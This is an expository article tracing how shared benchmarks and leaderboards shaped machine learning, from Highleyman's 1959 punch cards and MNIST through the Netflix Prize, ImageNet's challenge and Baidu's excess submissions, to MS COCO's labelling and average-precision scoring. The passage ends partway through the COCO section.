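# How Benchmarks and Leaderboards Steer Machine Learning Research: ImageNet, MS COCO, GLUE and Their Successors

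## What is a benchmark, and how did machine learning come to rely on them?

A benchmark in machine learning is a shared dataset with a fixed task and scoring method, which many research groups use to compare their systems. Most benchmarks come with a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score. ImageNet, which tests whether a system can name the object in a photograph, is probably the most famous. MS COCO tests whether a system can find objects in cluttered everyday scenes, and GLUE tests how well it understands English sentences.

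Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that researchers usually have to justify a new algorithm by beating the best earlier score on some benchmark. They count the 2024 Nobel Prize for John Jumper and Demis Hassabis as the first for benchmark-driven research, because their protein-structure models had far outperformed earlier methods on CASP, a prediction contest that began in 1994.

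### The parts of a benchmark

MNIST is a good benchmark to examine in detail because it is small and very old. It consists of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and the task is to identify the digit in each image. Burges, Cortes and LeCun made it from data that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had collected, and released it in 1998.

The images are split into two sets. A system learns from the training set, which has 60,000 images with the right answers, or labels. The test set has 10,000 other images and is used only for scoring. The separation matters because a system could memorise every training image, score perfectly on that set, and still fail on new digits. The metric is the rule that turns a system's answers into a number. For MNIST it is accuracy, the share of test images that the system labels correctly, or the error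 rate, the share it labels incorrectly.

For several years LeCun kept an informal leaderboard on his personal website. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a machine learning textbook, reproduce a snapshot from February 1999. A few of its rows:

| Method | Test error | Images wrong, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (a weighted sum of pixel values for each digit) | 12.0% | 1,200 |
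| Nearest neighbours (copies the label of the most similar training images) | 5.0% | 500 |
| Two-layer neural network, 300 hidden units | 4.7% | 470 |
| LeNet-5, a convolutional neural network, with distorted copies of the digits added in training | 0.8% | 80 |
| Boosted LeNet-4, several such networks combined | 0.7% | 70 |

The linear classifier is a baseline, a simple method whose score shows how much of the task is easy. It gets 88% of the digits right, so 90% from a new system would not be impressive. Boosted LeNet-4 had the best score at the time, which made it the state of the art. Current methods reach about 99.87%, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, which leaves 13 images wrong. Researchers now consider MNIST saturated, meaning it is too easy to separate good systems from better ones.

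### How far to trust a score

A test set is a sample. Had the makers of MNIST drawn a different 10,000 digits, every number in the table would have come out slightly different. If the test examples are independent draws from one source, and nobody used them in building the system, then the typical size of this chance variation, the standard error, for an accuracy *s* on *n* examples is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

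At 76% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.19 percentage points on a test set of 50,000 images and about 1.9 points on one of 500 examples. A gain from 76% to 77% is therefore solid evidence of improvement on the larger set but almost no evidence on the smaller one.

The two best systems on the 1999 leaderboard differ by ten images, or 0.1 points, and each score has a standard error of 0.08 to 0.09 points. Because both were tested on the same images, the comparison is somewhat more precise than the formula suggests. A fresh set of digits could still easily have reversed their order, although the linear classifier was too far behind to have overtaken either of them.

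Sampling error is easy to reduce with more data, but more data of the same kind can't establish what the score measures. Construct validity is how far a score measures the ability that people say it measures. For example, a score of 99% on MNIST means that a system can recognise nearly all of the test's single digits, which are centred and scaled to a standard size. Saying that the system can read handwriting is a much larger claim. External validity is how far a result holds on other data and in actual use.

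The origin of MNIST illustrates external validity. In NIST's original data, the training digits came from about two thousand Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high school students. MNIST mixed the two groups and split them again. This made the test statistically sound, since training and test images now came from the same mixture of writers, but it also removed the one built-in check on whether a system trained on the employees' digits could read the students'.

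### Hidden test sets and evaluation servers

The standard-error formula requires a fresh test set, a condition that is easy to break. Anyone can download the MNIST test images with their labels, try a hundred variants of a system, and publish the one that happened to do best. Duda and Hart warned of this in their 1973 textbook on pattern recognition, calling it "training on the testing data". The standard advice is to leave the test set unused until the end of a project, but researchers often run tens of thousands of evaluations on popular test sets, as Hardt and Recht note.

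The usual defence is a hidden test set. The benchmark's organisers withhold the test labels, and sometimes the test inputs too, and run an evaluation server. Competitors upload their predictions, or the system itself, and the server scores the answers against the hidden labels and returns the result, which normally appears on the leaderboard. Competitors can't train on labels they have never seen, and using the same scoring code for everyone prevents many scoring errors, both accidental and deliberate.

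Hiding the labels is not a complete defence, because each returned score reveals a little about them, and a team that submits often enough can still tune its system to them. Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions, therefore uses one secret test set for the running leaderboard and a second, untouched one to pick the winner.

### Highleyman's punch cards

The first machine learning benchmark dates from 1959, when Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, built a scanner and used it to collect 1,800 handwritten characters. Fifty people each wrote out the 26 capital letters and ten digits, and each character was stored on punch cards as a 12 by 12 grid of black or white dots. Several American laboratories were working on character recognition at the time, but each tested its methods on its own data, so nobody could tell whose methods were better.

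The shared data caused trouble almost immediately. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy on hand-printed characters. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) recounts that Highleyman and Kamentsky ran the same method on their own characters and got 19.6%. Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed him the cards. Bledsoe then trained his method on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten. This may be the first train-test split on record. His error rate was about 60%. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, used the same split and got an error rate of 41.7%. A group at the Stanford Research Institute later reduced it to 31.7%, and found in an informal trial that human readers misread 15.7% of the characters.

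The test set has 360 characters from ten writers, which gives Chow's figure a standard error of about 2.6 points. The true uncertainty is larger because one person's letters resemble each other. The data were still enough to show that every method performed poorly and that some performed better than others. Highleyman offered copies to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage, and described the set as an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". Perhaps fewer than twenty copies were sent out. The Stanford group concluded that the field needed finer scans, at least 20 by 20, and hundreds or even thousands of samples of each character. MNIST supplied these decades later, but only for digits.

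### DARPA and the neutral scorer

The researchers who received Highleyman's data evaluated their own results. Independent evaluation grew out of a dispute about research funding. In 1969 John Pierce, a vice president at Bell Labs, attacked speech recognition research as a waste of money, writing, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour". By the mid-1980s many American funders distrusted artificial intelligence as a whole because its researchers kept promising more than they delivered.

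In a speech recognition programme that began in 1986, Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency, set tasks with explicit numerical measures of success and brought in NIST to prepare the shared data and run the evaluations. NIST had no stake in any competitor's system, so a sceptical official could judge a system by its score without trusting the laboratory that built it. Kenneth Church, a language researcher who later wrote a tribute to Wayne, called the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof". One product of the programme was TIMIT, about five hours of recorded speech in which 630 people each read ten sentences.

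Researchers did not enjoy the evaluations at first. Orr and Kang cite a complaint that it was like "being in first grade again". But according to Church, the same people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, because a fixed test set with automatic scoring let them see immediately whether a change had helped. Some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA funding.

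A neutral scorer does not improve a benchmark's external validity, though. About 70% of TIMIT's speakers were men, 92% were white, and most worked for Texas Instruments. The makers left speakers with foreign accents off the published disc. Hardt and Recht find it unsurprising that early speech recognisers performed unequally across demographic groups.

The linguist Mark Liberman calls the arrangement the "common task" method. In Language Log's *Reproducible Science at AAAS 2011* (2011), he says it began as insurance against fraud and turned out to be an extraordinarily good way for researchers to communicate. He suspects that its most important effects were faster exchange of results and lower barriers to entry. That seems right for anyone outside the big laboratories, since a newcomer with a good idea no longer had to collect hours of speech, or have a reputation, before others would take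 the result seriously.

The statistician David Donoho went further and credited this arrangement with much of machine learning's success. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues quote his list of its three elements: a public training dataset, enrolled competitors with a common prediction task, and a referee who scores every entry on test data the competitors cannot see. *Pre-read*, Narayanan's 2024 note for a university course on the limits of prediction, also calls shared benchmarks a key to the field's rapid progress. It quotes Donoho's remark that no idea from machine learning is more neglected in the training of statisticians.

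Speech recognition improved greatly under the DARPA regime, and quick, trustworthy feedback on every change is a plausible reason. But it is hard to know how much the common tasks contributed, because there is no version of those decades without them to compare against, and computers got far faster over the same period. Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accepts that benchmarks drove progress but calls this "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson". He argues that benchmarks grew out of common sense and that researchers then used them in ways that broke the rules of statistical theory.

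### The UCI repository

University researchers in machine learning got their shared data from David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine. He wanted to compare his nearest-neighbour methods with the decision trees that Ross Quinlan had made popular, and thought it ridiculous that the field had no common store of datasets, so in 1987 he put his collection online for anyone to download. It became the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which now holds more than 500 datasets, and it helped to make train-and-test comparison the normal way of presenting a new algorithm. Researchers downloaded all the data, ran their own tests and reported their own results, with no independent referee.

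The repository added variety. A method that does well on many unrelated datasets probably doesn't owe its success to a quirk of one of them. Most of the datasets were small, however. The most popular, Ronald Fisher's iris data, has 150 flowers of three species. If 30 of them are held out as a test set, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is more than the 3.3 points gained by classifying one more flower correctly. By 1995 the repository was drawing complaints. Aha recalled that Lorenza Saitta used an invited workshop talk that year to denounce it for letting people publish dull papers that made a minor change to a known algorithm and reported a small improvement.

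### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix turned the common task into a public contest, offering $1 million to whoever could beat the accuracy of its film recommendation system, Cinematch, by 10%. It released about 100 million ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films, and kept back roughly three million more. Half of the hidden ratings were used for a live leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Datasets*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, count 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. Orr and Kang put the number of teams at about 40,000, which presumably includes the many that signed up but never submitted anything.

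The Netflix leaderboard showed clearly that matrix factorisation beat the methods then in use for film recommendation. This technique describes each film and each customer by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. It had been around for film recommendation since 1998, but its advantage had not been clear before the contest.

A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed the 10% threshold in June 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms, but Netflix never put the winning system into service. Its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running it. Netflix had also become much less interested in predicting DVD ratings, because it had launched streaming in 2007 and by 2009 could see what people watched and where they stopped.

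This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for raising it. Nobody cheated, and the winning system did predict ratings better. But the score did not include cost or usefulness, so the sponsor paid a million dollars for a last fraction of a percentage point of accuracy that it had no use for.

Netflix announced a sequel to the Netflix Prize in August 2009 but cancelled it after researchers had matched some supposedly anonymous customers to their public film reviews and lawsuits had followed. Other organizations continued to hold similar competitions. Kaggle opened in April 2010 and later ran hundreds of them for other companies, and the first yearly ImageNet competition also took place in 2010.

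## How did ImageNet turn computer vision toward deep learning?

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. It is best known for the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), an annual competition from 2010 to 2017 that used a subset of the photographs. In 2012 a deep neural network, meaning one with many layers, won by almost ten percentage points, and two years later nearly every team was using one. Deep learning, the training of such networks, has dominated computer vision ever since.

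### Collecting the photographs

Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published ImageNet in 2009. They wanted pictures for most of the nouns in English, so they took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy from general to specific. By August 2014 they had filled 21,841 categories with an average of 650 images each.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team collected images. They sent each category's synonyms to several image search engines. Each engine returns at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team also ran queries with words from the parent category added ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

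Many of the images that web searches returned for a category showed something else. An earlier collection, TinyImages, had gathered 80 million thumbnails from the web in a similar way, but nobody had checked them by hand, so it was a poor basis for scoring. The ImageNet team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to read a category's definition and mark the candidate images that fitted it. Several workers voted on each image, and harder categories needed more votes. It might take five people to settle whether a cat is Burmese, but far fewer to settle whether it is a cat. For each category, the team first collected at least ten votes per image on a small sample to work out how much agreement made a label trustworthy. It then gathered votes on each remaining image until they reached that level.

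Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 of the competition's test images themselves and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. Later audits found considerably more.

### Scaling up PASCAL VOC

ILSVRC took its format from PASCAL VOC, a yearly object recognition contest that began in 2005. PASCAL VOC had a public dataset, a common scoring system and a workshop where the best teams explained their methods. ILSVRC kept all three but was much larger, with 1,000 categories and 1,461,406 images in 2010, compared with 20 categories and 19,737 images in that year's PASCAL VOC.

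From 2012 the classification task used 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for tuning a system, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept hidden. Each category had between 732 and 1,300 training images. Researchers using Caltech 101, one of the first standard datasets for image classification, commonly trained on 15 to 30 images per category.

The organisers also made the categories much finer. PASCAL VOC had one category for dogs, while ILSVRC 2012 had 120 breeds. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt recalls companies "competing fiercely over the best dog breed classifiers". Few of those companies probably had much commercial interest in telling breeds apart, but they worked on it because about one in eight of the ILSVRC categories was a dog breed.

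### Why each system got five guesses

Labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much, so each image has one label. As a result, a system can be marked wrong for naming an object that is in the picture. If a photograph shows a strawberry and an apple and the label is "strawberry", the answer "apple" counts as an error.

The organisers' solution was top-5 error. A system names five categories for each image, and the answer counts as correct if any of the five matches the label. For *N* test images,

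$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j=1,\dots,5} d_{ij}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is 0 if guess *j* for image *i* matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. The minimum is 0 as soon as one guess is right. Top-1 error counts only the system's first choice.

Allowing five guesses helps when a photograph contains several objects, but it also helps a system that confuses similar breeds of terrier. On the 2010 test set, the network that started the deep learning boom had a top-1 error of 39.7% and a top-5 error of 18.9%, so in about half of the cases where its first guess was wrong, the correct label was among the other four. The organisers also tried top-1 error and a measure that penalised mistaking a dog for a container ship more than mistaking one breed of dog for another. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error, the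 simplest.

### The winners, 2010 to 2017

Russakovsky and colleagues give the results up to 2014. The organisers' slides for the final competition, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), chart the results from every year.

| Year | Winning team or network | Top-5 error | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% | Hand-designed image features and a simple classifier |
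| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | The same approach, with richer features |
| 2012 | AlexNet, University of Toronto | 16.4% | A deep convolutional network |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Several such networks, averaged |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, Google | 6.7% | A deeper network with filters of several sizes side by side |
| 2015 | ResNet, Microsoft | 3.57% | Up to 152 layers, with shortcuts between them |
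| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen, Chinese Ministry of Public Security | 3.0% | A combination of existing networks |
| 2017 | SENet, Momenta and University of Oxford | 2.25% | Blocks that reweight a layer's outputs |

The first two winners of the ImageNet challenge processed images in stages. A hand-designed formula summarised each small patch, for example by the directions of its edges. A second step combined the summaries into one long list of numbers, and only the last step, a classifier, learned from the labels. Researchers usually improved such systems by designing a better formula.

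A neural network learns all the stages together. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and applies a fixed function to the result. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training images. In a convolutional network, each unit covers only a small part of the image and uses the same weights as its neighbours (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, slides for *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). A pattern that the network learns to detect in one corner can therefore be detected anywhere.

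AlexNet, named after first author Alex Krizhevsky, had five convolutional layers and 60 million weights. The team trained it on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were made for video games and do many small calculations at once. They used dropout to stop the network from memorising the training images. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step so that no unit depends too heavily on another.

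The runner-up in 2012, a University of Tokyo team with hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%. The standard error on 100,000 images is about 0.1 points, so luck can't explain the gap between the winner and the runner-up. The categories changed between 2010 and 2012, so comparing the winning scores of those years directly is risky, but Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested a version of their network on the 2010 images. It had an error of 18.9%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner.

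Over the next few years, researchers focused mainly on making networks deeper. In 2014 Oxford's VGG team tested networks with up to 19 layers of weights. It came second in classification with an error rate of 7.3% and won the task that also required drawing a box around the object. GoogLeNet limited the computation its depth required by using layers that compress the data before each computationally intensive step.

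Simply adding layers stopped working, because very deep networks are hard to train. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, dealt with this by changing what each block of layers has to learn. If *x* is the input to a block, the output is

$$y = x + F(x)$$

where *F* is what the block's layers compute. The layers learn only a correction to their input. A block with nothing useful to add can drive *F* towards zero and pass *x* along unchanged, so extra depth is much less likely to do harm. The deepest residual network, or ResNet, that the team tested on ImageNet had 152 layers, eight times as many as VGG's, and still needed less computation.

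SENet made a smaller contribution in 2017, the squeeze-and-excitation block. Each layer of a convolutional network produces many maps of the image, one for each pattern it has learned to detect. The block averages each map down to one number and uses these numbers to set each map's weight. It adds little computation and can go into most existing networks.

From 2016 to 2017, the winning error fell by about 740 images out of 100,000, far more than chance would produce. But the 2017 error rate was only 2.25%, and roughly 0.3% of the images had wrong labels, so labelling mistakes probably accounted for a fair part of the remaining error. The organisers ended the yearly competition after 2017.

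### The human score

The common claim that computers overtook humans on ImageNet in 2015 is based on one person's error rate of 5.1%.

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside a list of the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. Untrained people did badly, mostly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the organisers relied on two annotators who practised first. One practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, at about a minute each, with an error of 5.1%, compared with GoogLeNet's 6.8% on the same images. The other practised on 100 images and then labelled 258, with an error of 12.0%, about twice GoogLeNet's on that sample.

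The 5.1% human error rate has a standard error of nearly 0.6 points, which doesn't account for the chance that another equally diligent person would have done better. In early 2015 Microsoft reported an error of 4.94%, Google 4.82% and Baidu, the Chinese search company, 4.58%, all within one standard error of the human score. ResNet's 3.57% is clearly better than this annotator's score, but two people together might have beaten it, because the two annotators were both wrong on only 2.4% of the 204 images they had in common.

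The kinds of error matter more than the totals. Of the first annotator's mistakes, 37% were confusions between similar breeds or species, and another 24% happened because the annotator didn't think of the right category. These mistakes came from gaps in memory and knowledge of animals. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's mistakes involved small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, and the annotator made no such mistakes. GoogLeNet also had trouble with photo filters, drawings, statues and plush toys. A system could therefore score better than a person on ImageNet even if its vision was much worse.

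### Baidu's 200 submissions

Baidu's 4.58% didn't stand for long. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) had presented it as a record that exceeded human performance. The result came from averaging six large networks, trained on a purpose-built supercomputer using many altered copies of the training images.

The evaluation server allowed each team two submissions a week. On 2 June 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between late November and mid-May, when the limit for that period was about 48. The team had made more than 40 of them during five days in March.

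The organisers gave two reasons why this mattered. A team that tests many nearly identical systems can report the luckiest one, and it can also use the test scores to decide what to build next. We can estimate the first advantage. If all 200 systems were equally good and chance affected each one independently, with a standard error of about 0.07 points, the luckiest would score roughly 0.18 points better than the average. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.24 points. Real variants of one system make mostly the same mistakes, so luck probably contributed less than 0.18 points. Nobody can say how much the second advantage contributed.

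The organisers told the team that its results were not comparable with anyone else's and asked Baidu to stay away from the server and the competition for 12 months, which amounted to a ban. Ren Wu, the team's leader, apologised for what he called a mistake. Baidu reportedly fired him, and he denied cheating, according to EnterpriseTech's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing*. Microsoft's ResNet beat the disputed record by a full percentage point later that year.

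The affair suggests how much teams had come to value a quarter of a percentage point. The extra submissions were hard to spot. The server could count submissions per account, but the organisers took more than five months to notice that 30 accounts belonged to one team.

### Pretrained networks

ImageNet also influenced researchers who had no interest in its competition. Most vision problems come with far fewer labelled images than ImageNet has, and a large network that starts from random weights will usually memorise a small dataset. Researchers found that they could train a network on ImageNet (pretraining), replace the final layer, which scores the 1,000 categories, with a new one for their own task, and continue training on their own data (fine-tuning). This works because the early layers come to detect edges, colours and textures, which are useful for almost any photograph.

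By 2014, pretraining a network on classification data and then fine-tuning it was common in ILSVRC's own object detection task, which required a box around every object from 200 categories. ImageNet's results page lists "Pretraining on ILSVRC12 classification data" for GoogLeNet and fine-tuning for Virginia Tech's system.

Russakovsky and colleagues give a rough measure of how much the extra data helped object detection. The detection score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a system misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. Adding the classification images raised NEC's 2013 score from 19.6 to 20.9 and the University of Amsterdam's 2014 score from 32.0 to 35.4. Most of the detection training images already came from ImageNet's classification data, so these gains probably understate the benefit in other fields, where a team with a few thousand medical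 scans, for example, had much more to gain.

Through pretraining, better ImageNet networks could improve other systems too. Kaiming He and colleagues put their deeper network into a detector and got a 28% relative improvement in object detection on MS COCO, which they attributed entirely to the network's depth. Results like this gave detection researchers good reason to follow the ILSVRC leaderboard.

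### How much credit does the dataset deserve?

Hardt calls ImageNet "inseparable from the deep learning revolution" of the 2010s. The description is fair, but it leaves open what the dataset contributed and what would have happened without it.

The best argument for the dataset's importance is its size. AlexNet had 60 million weights, or about 47 for every ILSVRC training image. With PASCAL VOC 2010 it would have had about 3,000 per image, even if the team had trained on every image in the collection. Dropout and altered copies of images help prevent memorisation, but it is very unlikely that they could have made up for such a large shortage of images.

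However, the data alone were not enough. Teams in 2010 and 2011 had about as many images as AlexNet's team, but the winners still used hand-designed features. Those methods seem to have been close to their limit. Xerox's team won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8% and got 27.1% in 2012, though the 2012 set had many more dog breeds.

GPUs were necessary too, since training a network of AlexNet's size on ordinary processors would have been very slow. Wu and colleagues credited the recent success of neural networks to larger datasets and more computing power. They reported that 32 GPUs brought one of their networks to 80% accuracy almost 25 times faster than a single GPU did. A team with that much hardware can test many more ideas in a month. But GPUs were not enough by themselves either. The University of Amsterdam had already used a GPU to train a classifier in 2011, with hand-designed features,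 and its classification error was 31.0%.

The convolutional network was much older than AlexNet. LeNet-5, from the 1999 MNIST leaderboard, was also one. AlexNet was larger and used better training methods, but its design was recognisably similar.

The competition itself was probably the main reason other researchers changed their minds so quickly. Neural networks had a poor reputation in computer vision before 2012, but a ten-point win on hidden labels, in a contest the losing teams had chosen to enter, was much harder to dismiss than a paper reporting good results on its authors' own data. In 2013, 24 teams took part, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used convolutional networks. Entries rose from 29 in 2012 to 172 in 2016.

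After the switch to deep learning, more data and better methods each continued to improve results. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the larger 2014 training set raised the score of the University of Amsterdam's detection system by 3.7 points, and that a year of improvements to the method added nearly six more.

Deep learning would very likely have reached computer vision without ImageNet. By 2012, deep networks were also advancing in speech recognition, which didn't depend on labelled photographs, and GPUs were getting cheaper regardless of what vision researchers did. Without a large dataset and a public contest, though, the change could easily have taken several years longer, although the exact delay can't be known. Researchers would also have found it harder to tell which designs were worth copying.

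### The "person" categories

WordNet's nouns include many words for people, some of them insults or slurs. The ImageNet team had collected photographs for these words the same way it had for dog breeds. It asked workers whether a picture fitted a category, which is a reasonable question about a whippet but not about a "loser", and nobody had properly screened the categories themselves.

Few people outside the field noticed until September 2019, when the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew attention to *ImageNet Roulette*, a website that labelled visitors' photographs using a system trained on the person categories. It gave some visitors racist labels. That month the ImageNet team announced that it had judged 1,593 of the 2,832 person categories offensive or potentially offensive and would remove them, along with about 600,000 images. It later concluded that only 158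 of the 2,832 were both inoffensive and recognisable from a photograph.

None of this affected scores in the competition, because its 1,000 categories include only three kinds of people: a groom, a baseball player and a scuba diver. This may partly explain why the problem lasted ten years. Thousands of researchers had studied the competition subset closely, but they had little reason to look at the rest of the collection.

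### ImageNet in 2025 and 2026

The most ambitious laboratories no longer compete on ImageNet. Hardt dates the end of its era to the success of large language models, which learn from unlabelled text and attracted much of the money and attention that image classification once had. By 2022 the best systems' first guess already matched each image's single label on about 91% of the validation images, which left little room for improvement.

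Researchers still use ImageNet as a convenient common test. They can report the top-1 accuracy of a new network design or training method, and readers will know roughly how good it is because hundreds of earlier papers report the same measure. Developers of image generators also use the dataset. They train a model to produce pictures of each of the 1,000 categories, then measure how closely the pictures as a group resemble the real photographs.

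ImageNet also remains standard teaching material. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model, introduces ILSVRC as "the benchmark that drove this" in a chapter on classic architectures. The next chapter shows students how to load a pretrained network with one line of code.

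## What did MS COCO change in how machines are taught to see?

MS COCO, short for Microsoft Common Objects in Context, is a collection of 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes in which paid workers outlined 2.5 million objects. The first half came out in 2014. An ImageNet classifier names one object per photograph, but a system tested on COCO has to name and locate every object from a fixed list of categories. The task is called object detection if the system draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each object, and instance segmentation if it marks the object's exact pixels, called a mask. COCO has been the standard benchmark for both tasks for over a decade.

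### Everyday scenes

Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, argued that existing systems worked fairly well only on what they called iconic pictures. An image search for "bike", for example, returns bicycles in profile, unobstructed, near the centre of a neat photograph. A bicycle in a real street is more likely to be in the background, half hidden by a parked car, and sometimes an object is so small or blurred that it can be identified only from its surroundings.

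To find ordinary scenes, the team searched amateur photographs on Flickr for two objects at once. A search for "dog" mostly returned iconic pictures of large, centred dogs. A search for "dog + car" returned many more untidy scenes, which usually contained several other kinds of object. The team also paired objects with types of scene, and had workers remove iconic pictures that got through.

COCO images have 7.7 labelled objects on average, compared with 3.0 in ImageNet's detection data and 2.3 in PASCAL VOC. Only 10% of COCO images contain a single category of object, while over 60% of images in each of the other two datasets do.

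COCO's categories are much broader than ImageNet's, with one for dogs instead of 120. The team wanted words that people ordinarily use, so they drew up 272 candidates, partly by asking children aged four to eight to name everything they could see, and then voted on them. They left out things without clear boundaries, such as sky and grass.

MS COCO has 91 object categories, but the released labels cover only 80. Hats, shoes and eyeglasses were left out because there were too many to outline; doors, windows, mirrors and street signs because they were ambiguous; plates and desks because workers confused them with bowls and dining tables; and blenders and hairbrushes because they were too rare. A detector could therefore get a perfect COCO score without being able to recognize a door.

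COCO's pictures were harder than PASCAL VOC's. Lin and colleagues trained a detector from before the deep learning boom on PASCAL VOC, and its average precision was 29.6 out of 100 on PASCAL VOC but 16.9 on COCO. Training the same detector on COCO raised its COCO score to 19.1 but lowered its PASCAL VOC score to 26.8. The team suspected that difficult examples act as noise for a model too simple to learn from them.

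### 70,000 hours of labelling

Checking each of 328,000 images for each of 91 categories would have taken about 30 million yes-or-no questions, and the objects would still have needed outlining. The COCO team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, as the ImageNet team had, and divided the work into three stages.

In the first stage, workers identified which categories each image contained. They went through 11 broad groups, such as animals and vehicles, and could skip a whole group if they saw nothing from it. Otherwise, they dragged an icon for each category they saw onto one example of it. Eight people labelled each image, and a category counted as present if any of them marked it. The team cared mainly about misses, because later stages could remove false alarms. If each worker has an even chance of noticing an object, the chance that all eight miss it is $0.5^8$, or 0.4%. This stage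 took about 20,000 hours.

Next, eight workers per image marked each example of a given category with a cross, up to ten per worker, using a magnifying tool for the small ones. This took another 10,000 hours.

Outlining was the slowest stage, at over 22 hours per 1,000 objects, or about 80 seconds each. At that rate, 2.5 million objects take about 55,000 hours. To save money, only one worker drew each outline. Workers first had to pass a drawing test for the category, and only about a third did. Three to five other people then judged each outline and sent bad ones back. When an image held more than ten or so objects of one category, such as a truckload of bananas, workers painted the rest as a single "crowd" region, which the scoring ignores.

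Lin and colleagues put the total at over 70,000 hours, roughly 35 years of full-time work for one person.

### How COCO scores a detector

A detector's box almost never matches the labelled box exactly, so the scoring needs a rule for what is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

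The IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Suppose an object fills a box of 100 by 100 pixels and the detector's box is the right size but 20 pixels too far to the left. The overlap is 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels. The union is 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. The same formula works for masks.

A detection counts as correct if it has the right category and its IoU with a labelled object reaches a chosen threshold. Each labelled object can match only one detection, so a second box around the same dog counts as a false positive.

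Detectors also attach a confidence to every box. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) describes how the scoring uses it. For each category, the scorer ranks the detections from all images together, from most to least confident. Going down the list, it tracks precision, the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall, the share of all labelled objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after the curve is smoothed so that precision never rises as recall increases.

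For example, suppose a test set contains four dogs and a detector reports five boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision is 1 up to a recall of one half, 0.75 from there to three quarters, and 0 for the last quarter because the detector never finds the fourth dog. The area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69. If the detector had given its first mistake lower confidence than the third correct box, AP would have been 0.75, so a detector can score higher by assigning lower confidence to its mistakes.

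Before COCO, the standard was to compute AP at a single IoU threshold of 0.50. COCO's main score averages over ten thresholds *t*, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and over the 80 categories *c*:

$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{80}\sum_{c=1}^{80}\text{AP}_c(t)$$

The box that was 20 pixels off passes four of the ten thresholds (0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65). A detector that found every object, raised no false alarms and misplaced every box by that proportion would score 100 under the old rule and 40 under COCO's.

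### A reward for precision

Under the old rule, improving that detector further would not have raised its score. Under COCO's rule, halving the error to 10 pixels raises the IoU to 0.82 and the score from 40 to 70. To pass all ten thresholds, the error must be no more than about 2.5 pixels. This gave researchers a strong reason to work on exact positions and outlines, which had previously added little to leaderboard scores.

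Detectors had plenty of room to improve. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) tested fifty of them on segmentation. One of the simplest, built on a 50-layer ResNet, scored 58.5 at the 0.50 threshold, 39.8 at 0.75, and only 1.7 at 0.95.

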